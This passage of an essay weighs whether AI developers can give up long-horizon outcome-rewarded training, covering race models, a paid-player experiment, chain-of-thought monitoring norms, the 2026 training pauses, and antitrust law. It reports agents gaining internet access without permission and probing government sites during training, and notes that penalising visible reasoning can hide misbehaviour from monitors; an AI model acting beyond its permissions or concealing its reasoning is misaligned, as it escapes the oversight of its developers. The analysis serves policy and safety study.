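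There is good evidence that Chinese developers would carry on if American ones slowed down, but weaker evidence that China is racing for world dominance. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of such a race in Chinese leaders' public statements or behavior, and they see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They warn that American talk of a race could start one. A country that develops AI quickly for economic reasons would still catch up with a rival that stopped, but it might be more willing than one seeking dominance to accept limits on the most dangerous work.

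凤凰网's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a Chinese news item from October, reports that Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, thinks Chinese developers feel the dangers of AI less than Americans do because their models are weaker. He said they should catch up first, and that they will come to the same judgement as the leading American companies once their technology is good enough. If he means the level that American models had reached by September 2026, and Chinese models lag by seven months, Chinese developers would get there in about April 2027.

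## What race models and experiments show

Whether one developer can give up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training depends largely on how its rivals would respond. No frontier developer has yet given up a valuable training method, so nobody has seen that response. Researchers have instead built mathematical models of AI races and paid people to play simplified versions as games.

### A model of teams that can cut corners

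Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model that later studies still cite. It works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability, c. Chance sets it between 0 and a maximum, μ, and every value in that range is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions.
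- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

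Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, and both teams know this. If A chooses safety level s, B can overtake it only by dropping below s − 0.3. B would then have an AI that works with a probability of about s − 0.3, so that is what B can expect from winning. If B lets A win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The two are equal when

s = 0.3 / e.

A can choose that much safety because B has no reason to undercut it. If A chose more, B would overtake. Raising hostility from 0.5 to 1 lowers A's safety level from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%. A team whose lead is at least as large as the hostility level, e, can be completely safe and still win.

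The risk also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en). The table gives the average risk of disaster in four cases, calculated from the model's formulas.

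| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, less hostility (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more than corner-cutting. It is usually more dangerous when there are more teams. Surprisingly, it is safest when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions.

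This is a problem for proposals to let outsiders publish how fast each company is progressing. It also means Anthropic's redactions in METR's report may improve safety, since they keep rivals from learning exactly how close they are. But the teams in the model make no promises, so the model doesn't cover information about whether a rival is keeping one. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

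### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Carlsmith's claim that AI companies may be in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma depends on a few quantities. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) identifies them in a RAND model of two countries, and the arithmetic is the same for two companies. Each side develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to get there receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower side's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both sides lose c because of the added danger.

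In an invented example, A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. With a shared cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one side's expected payoff.

| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | Rival goes slowly | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 6 | 3 |
| Accelerate | 7 | 5 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by accelerating, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither accelerated (6 each instead of 5). Raising the shared loss to 3 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice.

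| Stag hunt (c = 3) | Rival goes slowly | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

Now each side prefers to go slowly if the other does. The game changes where the shared cost equals the expected gain from accelerating, which is

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) = 0.25 × 8 = 2.

In a stag hunt, a side should go slowly if it thinks the chance that its rival will also go slowly is greater than this gain divided by the shared cost. That threshold is 2/3 in the example, and it would fall to 20% if the shared cost were 10.

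The choice therefore depends on how much more first place is worth than second, how much haste improves the chance of getting it, and how much danger haste adds. Limiting one training method could reduce a company's chance of coming first by less than a general slowdown would. If giving up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training cut that chance only from 50% to 45%, the gain from keeping the method would be 0.4 in this example. Both companies would then prefer joint restraint if the method added more than 0.4 to the shared harm. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that defecting is the better choice for AI developers whatever the others do, but that is true only when the danger is small compared with the gain.

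A LessWrong post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar argument using the probability of disaster. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a disaster and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one, and count a world in which nobody builds it as 0. If the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − p) × W − p × D, so pausing is better when

p > W / (W + D).

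A 10% risk of disaster is enough to make the race a stag hunt if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a rival that has paused cannot win. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, according to the post. A commenter objects that powerful AI might save a decision-maker from dying of old age, which could make winning worth much more to that person. The author grants that this might influence the heads of AI companies.

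### Whether one side's restraint helps

In both RAND tables, a side whose rival accelerates should accelerate too, because the shared harm is the same whether one side accelerates or both do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of when to invest. Normally a company should delay an investment that could go badly wrong, but a catastrophe that hits both sides equally cancels out of each side's comparison, so both rush to invest.

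The assumption is doubtful, since two hurried companies have more chances to cause an accident than one. If the second racer in the stag hunt example added more than 2 to the shared cost, going slowly would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Likewise, according to the LessWrong post, mutual restraint can become the only stable outcome if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety, rather than choosing between fast and slow. As more companies join, each spends a larger share on speed. Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

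The same model gives some support to unilateral restraint. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, it predicts that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors will slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause will make the next such promise harder to believe.

Companies also make this choice repeatedly, which can help them cooperate. In a repeated version of the RAND model, two sides can keep to a slow pace if each threatens to race permanently once the other speeds up. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both sides benefit more in the meantime from going slowly than from racing. As AGI gets closer, less time remains to punish a side that cheats. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models two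 countries that can sabotage each other and finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse.

### An experiment with paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an idealised AI race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African.

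The researchers matched players in pairs and told them they represented companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half steps. Two Safe choices earned each player 1 unit of money, and two Unsafe choices earned each 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

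Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out all of that player's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The table gives the expected earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round against a rival who does the same.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Only this player unsafe | Only the rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
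|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, both players do better if they both race. At 60% and 90%, the choice between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe is a stag hunt. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 52%. But players could also change their choices during the race, which makes a player who always chooses Safe easy to exploit. A rival can beat that player by half a step by choosing Unsafe just once, which carries only a 10% risk of a setback in a nine-round race with a 90% maximum.

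After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, would help explain their behaviour. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

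They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to each other. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to about 70%.

The finding in the paper's title is much less secure. After both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This association is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put them there. Fernández Domingos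 and Han accept that their results show associations, not causes.

Language models are cheaper than human players, but so far they are a poor substitute. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven models in the same kind of race, with two to five players. Some could recite the rules well but were bad at tracking the race or calculating expected earnings. Giving them correct arithmetic, or changing the format of their answers, could change what they did later even though the rules stayed the same. A simulation this sensitive to presentation is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

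### From players to companies

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models for a real developer, and raising one invented number from 1 to 3 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The models are therefore more useful for working out which facts to look for than for predicting what Anthropic or OpenAI would do.

The experiment measured real behaviour, but the players were strangers competing for a bonus of at most £5. They couldn't negotiate, sign an agreement or ask a government for rules, and they had no customers or staff to lose. Each player's risk was also private, so losing the race protected a player from a setback, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the people at every company. This shared risk might make real developers more careful than the players, or it might make a company that expects its rivals to race anyway think it has little to lose by joining in.

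All this work also treats safety as a single quantity that a developer can raise only by giving up speed. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Giving up a training method need not follow that ratio. In the earlier example of teams A and B, with hostility of 1, A's lead of 0.3 lets it reach a safety level of 0.3. Suppose that giving up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training would add 0.4 to A's safety and lower its score by only 0.1. A could give up the method, use the remaining 0.2 of its lead for other precautions and still win, with a safety level of 0.6. The risk of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would do this out of self-interest. If giving up the method instead added 0.1 to A's safety and lowered its score by 0.4, A would do better to keep it and use its lead for other precautions. The experiments on MONA have not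 shown which case is closer to the truth for a frontier agent.

### Restraint by a leader or a laggard

Adding a third team to the model shows why a developer's position matters. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, hostility is 1, and every team knows all three capabilities. The risk depends on the gap between the top two teams still in the race.

| Who withdraws | Gap between the top two | Risk of disaster |
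|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 70% |
| The leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| The second team | 0.4 | 60% |
| The third team | 0.3 | 70% |

When the leader withdraws, two closely matched teams compete for first place. With its American rivals so close, a leader that stopped completely could well set off such a contest. It would do better to choose a limit that delays it by less than its lead. If the lead is only a few weeks, this rules out most limits that would slow it substantially, unless its rivals accept them too.

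A close second has a better case for holding back alone, because its withdrawal gives the leader more time to be careful. But this helps only if the leader notices and spends the extra time on safety rather than on extending its lead. The second team would also give up its chance of winning, which a laggard that fears being left behind is least willing to do. If a developer further back holds back, it makes no difference in this model, although it might in reality if that developer's AI could cause a disaster.

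These results assume that every team is equally careful and takes risks only because of competition. Under that assumption, if one of two racing teams withdrew, the other would choose complete safety and the risk would fall to zero. Amodei worries about rivals that would be careless even without a competitor close behind, and a leader's withdrawal looks worse against such rivals than it does here.

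## What earlier restraint cost developers, and who gained

The models and the experiment use invented numbers for what a developer loses by holding back. Real developers have held back, though never for long. A few years ago, some AI safety researchers hoped that developers would reward good steps rather than good results, which is the closest parallel to giving up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training.

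### The decline of process rewards

Anthropic publicly favoured this approach. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) compared outcome rewards to trial and error, and process rewards to lessons from an expert coach. It argued that if an overseer had to approve each step, people would still understand what the system did, and the system would not be rewarded for deceiving them or gathering resources. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising way to train safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities".

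Early experiments gave some support to the idea that developers could judge a model's reasoning steps, rather than only its final answers, without losing performance. In OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a language model wrote many solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model chose among them. The second model chose a correct solution for 78% of problems when it had learned to judge each step, and for 72% when it had learned only from final answers. The researchers called this a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance a developer loses by using a safer method. But they did not use either kind of judgement to train the model that wrote the solutions. DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had found the two methods about equal on final answers. Outcome rewards left more mistakes in the reasoning but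 needed less human labelling.

By 2025 outcome rewards had prevailed over the alternative. In an online discussion that year, one safety researcher said this was mainly because they worked better, so arguing for the alternative no longer made much sense. The harms people had feared had also not yet appeared. Models still reasoned in words people could follow, and when they cheated, their reasoning usually showed it. He concluded that developers are under strong pressure to cross a safety line if doing so makes models more capable or poses no serious immediate danger.

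Rohin Shah replied that there had hardly been an agreed position. He recalled that many people at OpenAI wanted to avoid process rewards for safety reasons, because the rewarded steps would include the model's written reasoning. At Google DeepMind, he said, perhaps five to ten people out of thousands favoured process rewards on safety grounds. Another participant remembered it much the same way.

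The two accounts are compatible, but Shah's makes the episode weaker evidence that competition makes developers abandon restraint. If few developers ever meant to rely on process rewards, they gave up little by choosing the method that worked better. None of them appears to have kept to process rewards, so there is no case of a developer losing customers by doing so. Anthropic had at least published a preference for process rewards, but it made no commitment to them and now trains agents by reinforcement learning, as its rivals do.

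Shah did not think the matter was settled. He had never objected to outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable answers, and cared much more about long tasks whose results are hard to judge.

### The norm against training on visible reasoning

OpenAI's objection to process rewards has grown into a separate norm that developers should not train a model's visible reasoning to look good. Researchers from several organisations argued for it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Training that punishes an agent for writing out plans to misbehave may remove the warning without stopping the misbehaviour. The paper recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of visible reasoning, but the recommendation is not binding.

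OpenAI says it tries to follow this norm, which it has come to depend on. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it has monitored all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Automated investigators read the agents' actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Leaving the reasoning alone adds much less than the monitoring does.

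Other developers have trained on reasoning, on purpose or by mistake. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance, and later scored the reasoning as well as the answer for harmful content. It did so months before the paper appeared, so it broke no promise. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the scoring programs access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. A company that intends to follow the norm can therefore break it without noticing, and outsiders would rarely find out unless the company told them.

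A developer that doesn't punish bad thoughts during training gives up an easy way to make its models look better. One researcher predicted in 2025 that companies would find that this punishment reduced bad behaviour after release, and would face commercial pressure to use it. Developers have less reason to polish the reasoning for customers, because a smaller model can write a tidy summary. The norm against training on the reasoning has probably lasted better than the hope for process rewards because it interferes so little with making models more capable. The researcher who explained the decline of process rewards expected developers to abandon this norm just as quickly once breaking it became useful enough. Developers would have that incentive to break a limit on long-horizon training from the start.

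### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two interruptions to training in 2026.

| Developer | Announced | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| Anthropic | About 1 September | Several weeks | Some training of unreleased models |
| OpenAI | 25 September | At most 11 days | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models |
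| Anthropic | 30 November | At least six weeks | The start of pre-training for its next model |

OpenAI paused training for the second time after an agent gained internet access without permission during a test on 20 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, wrote that the incident suggested August's security improvements had been insufficient. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The rewards in the training run where the incident happened had already penalised such behaviour. OpenAI abandoned that run and planned to start a new one.

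OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred, but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival that wanted to match the pause could not have known from OpenAI's announcements that it was over. Barring internet access restricts what the agents can reach during training but does not change what they are rewarded for.

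Nolan reported that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the trouble. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI brought in, described the agents as seeking a higher score and saw no long-term scheme. Little else in the public record fits the worry about outcome rewards as well. Both companies increased monitoring, tightened security and added safety training, then resumed reinforcement learning.

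Rivals did not visibly exploit the first pause. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake, though he noted the companies had no formal agreement. Anthropic also paused, but it may have been reacting to its own incidents rather than to OpenAI. Some people in the industry credited the employees' open letter. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced any pause. Meta caught up with the leaders by October, but a few weeks' delay at OpenAI can explain little of that, since a frontier model usually takes months to build.

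OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, and its researchers were still running experiments at a record rate in mid-August. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI also expected to have to "hit pause" again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

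### Models withheld or released to few

Holding back a finished model costs a company more directly, because it has already paid for the training. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. Within about a week, OpenAI responded with a cybersecurity model restricted to vetted users, which matched Anthropic's restriction but also showed that OpenAI had something similar to offer.

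Anthropic's sales did not visibly suffer. Its revenue grew about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, according to figures in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It was selling other strong models at the time, so most customers lost nothing they already had.

OpenAI's restraint with its Astra model was shorter. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities and would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later. Demand was then so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Even if some customers left during the delay, the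 company still had more demand than its computing power could serve.

### Older delays

OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, and released larger versions in stages until November. In August, two graduate students published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing power. The case shows how quickly others can copy a withheld model. It doesn't show how many customers a developer loses by withholding one, because OpenAI had no commercial product at the time.

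Anthropic's first Claude model is a better test. *Core Views on AI Safety* explains that the company trained it in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and by one estimate it had 100 million users within two months. Anthropic did not release Claude publicly until March 2023. OpenAI's revenue was still about three times Anthropic's in 2025, according to figures in *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*, an article from Tencent's technology news service. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026 through sales to businesses.

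By delaying, Anthropic may therefore have lost the mass market for chatbots, though it still became the larger company by revenue. But it was small and little known in 2022, and nobody can tell whether an early Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did.

Google had also kept a capable chatbot, LaMDA, from the public, partly out of concern for safety and its reputation. After ChatGPT's success, it rushed to release a rival, Bard, in early 2023, and an error in the advertising contributed to a one-day fall of about $100 billion in its parent company's market value. The delay was expensive. Google has since returned to the frontier, but it had far more money and computing power to help it recover than most developers would.

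### Customers and investors

The Tencent article makes the usual commercial argument that if a company delays a product by three months for safety checks and a rival releases a better model after a week, customers, software developers and investors quickly move to the rival. The ChatGPT case fits this argument. The pauses of 2026 do not test it well because they were much shorter and left existing products on sale.

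Some customers were nevertheless uneasy, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. The report came before Anthropic's public offering, when the effect of the companies' pledges on investors was still unclear. A customer that builds its product on a developer's models has reason to worry if the next model may come late. However, no published figures appear to show customers leaving because of a pause.

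Anthropic's decision to pause some training in the third quarter is a poor explanation for why its revenue growth slowed to about 47% that quarter. The pause affected models that customers could not yet buy, and growth of 144% in a single quarter would have been hard to repeat anyway. OpenAI also paused that quarter, so customers who disliked pauses had no obvious reason to prefer it.

Investors have not reacted badly so far to Anthropic's latest delay, a six-week postponement of pre-training. The company's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the first day of trading, but that was before it announced the delay. By 4 December, four days after the announcement, they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Newly listed shares move for many reasons, so the rise is evidence only that the delay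 did not seriously alarm investors.

Slowing down might suit some companies. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If customers care more about price and reliability, a developer could save money by slowing down, and a general slowdown would cost less than its critics expect. This applies less to a limit on long-horizon training because, if developers are right about its value, that training is what makes agents reliable on long jobs.

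### Staff

Some researchers have left companies they considered too cautious, while others have left over recklessness. The clearest example of someone leaving over caution is Noam Shazeer, who helped build Google's early chatbot and left in 2021 after the company would not release it. He co-founded Character.AI, which offered chatbots to the public. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back, The Wall Street Journal reported that year.

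More of the well-known departures have been over too little restraint than too much. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. In 2026 Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton left Anthropic over its part in the race. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

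A count of public resignations would exaggerate how many people leave over a danger to the public, because they have a reason to announce it, while people who find their employer too slow can just take another job. No prominent researcher appears to have left OpenAI or Anthropic in protest at the pauses of 2026.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. This supports Amodei's claim that a reputation for responsibility attracts staff, but Anthropic was also growing fast from a smaller base, and its employees could expect their shares to rise. In the same year Meta, which had no comparable reputation for safety, hired several leading OpenAI researchers with very large pay offers, so rivals can still outbid a cautious company for some people.

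Staff who remain may now be pressing for more restraint. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people who said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some employees thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

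Keeping a model for internal use only would cost a company sales but could still help it build the next model, so it is a poor substitute for limiting training. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. If doubts among staff are as widespread as the article suggests, giving up a dangerous method might keep some of them from resigning. Restraint could therefore retain some staff as well as drive others away, although supporters of staying at the frontier emphasise the losses.

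### Whether the gainers were less careful

The argument against stopping alone assumes that less careful companies gain. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, publishes the best-known comparison of how careful companies are. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received a D or slightly worse. No company scored above a D on its plans to prevent catastrophe from AI it could no longer control.

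Customers' money moved mostly between the two companies at the top. Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI in revenue, was at least as careful by this measure. If OpenAI gave up a training method and lost business customers, Anthropic would probably gain some of them, and the average standard of care might not fall. Meta is better evidence that less careful companies gain when others hold back. Its grade was much lower, and it reached the frontier in the autumn after refusing to join a slowdown. It gained ground on companies that were pausing, although the pauses probably did not cause this. Nobody had published a comparable index in 2022, so it is hard to say whether ChatGPT's success rewarded less care or only a different view of the risks.

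The grades predate the incidents and pauses of 2026 and rely heavily on what companies publish. A company with good policies can still train dangerous agents. Incident counts are no fairer, because a developer that looked less hard would have a cleaner record. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it found many of the incidents through a broad review of its own records. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI let both organisations publish their findings and says it has repaired the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, though the reviewers have not verified the repairs.

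### Why a lasting limit is different

None of these cases shows what a company would lose by giving up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training for good. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training for weeks or postponed its start. Customers could keep using models already trained with outcome rewards, and could expect the next models to benefit from such training too.

A permanent disadvantage would also grow. Suppose that giving up the method slowed a developer's progress by 10%. The developer would fall two weeks behind after 140 days, which is the length of OpenAI's first pause, and more than five weeks behind after a year. A three-month lead would disappear in two and a half years. Customers who tolerated the pause might therefore react to a permanent limit only after it had been in force for some time, and they might never react if the method turned out to matter little for the tasks they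 pay for.

More pacing of the kind companies now propose will not necessarily fill this gap. OpenAI has suggested that developers set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In response, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit based on it alone without shortening any training episodes. A developer could learn more by training two versions of the same agent, one with capped episodes, and offering both to customers at the same price.

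## How competition law treats rivals who agree to limit a training method

A developer does not break competition law by deciding alone to give up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with its rivals that they will all give it up. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, is based on the idea that rivalry between companies brings customers better products at lower prices. Courts therefore distrust agreements between rivals even when the companies mean well.

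The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the rule only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies agreed and that their agreement unreasonably restrained competition.

The lawyer Nicholas Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that both government and private parties can bring such a case. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can sue too. Private businesses and individuals bring most of the suits, and those who win receive three times what they lost (treble damages).

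### When statements and parallel conduct become an agreement

Companies can agree without signing anything, but to find an agreement, a court needs more evidence than that they did the same thing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers complained that regional phone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding.

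Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, as in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He asked them to make other cinemas charge at least 25 cents for later showings of their best films and stop showing those films in double bills. The distributors largely complied. Nobody could prove that they had discussed the request, but the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed, because each knew the others had received it and each risked losing business if it acted alone.

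Amodei's September essay was also an open invitation to rivals, and three of them welcomed it the same day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that subscribers who sued four developers that month built their complaint from such public statements. But the rivals' replies contained few specific terms, whereas the distributors received exact instructions and mostly followed them. The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

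Courts also look for conduct that would make no business sense unless rivals did the same. Several AI companies have argued publicly that restraint by one company is self-defeating. If three of them shortened their training episodes in the same month, a plaintiff could quote those arguments as evidence of a deal, and the companies would need to show that each had its own reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic could do that for their 2026 pauses, since both had just had incidents with their own agents.

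Conditional restraint is legally riskier than unilateral restraint because it can lead to an agreement. A company that says "we will limit the length of our training episodes if you limit yours" has made something close to an offer, which a rival could accept by acting. OpenAI makes a related promise in its charter. If a careful project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the two would then have an agreement.

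The FTC can also challenge an offer that no rival accepts, under a separate law against unfair methods of competition. In 2006 Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, settled FTC charges that its chief executive had used a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A developer can largely avoid this risk by announcing what it will do, giving its own reasons, and not making its plan conditional on what rivals do.

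### Two tests for an agreement

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court chooses between two tests. Under the per se rule, it finds the agreement illegal without hearing any justification. Courts apply this rule to agreements that almost always harm customers, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. Competitors restrict output when they agree to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would.

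Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The companies then give a justification, such as a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive arrangement.

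Companies much prefer the rule of reason, but they can still lose under it. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), American universities had agreed to limit how many of their football games appeared on television. Although this was plainly an output restriction, the Supreme Court used the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. It still struck the plan down. Felstead notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, as they would with a limit on how companies train AI.

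### Three developers cap their training episodes

Suppose three frontier developers agree not to reward outcomes in training episodes longer than 100 actions. Each can still set its own prices, build larger models and sell as many agents as it likes.

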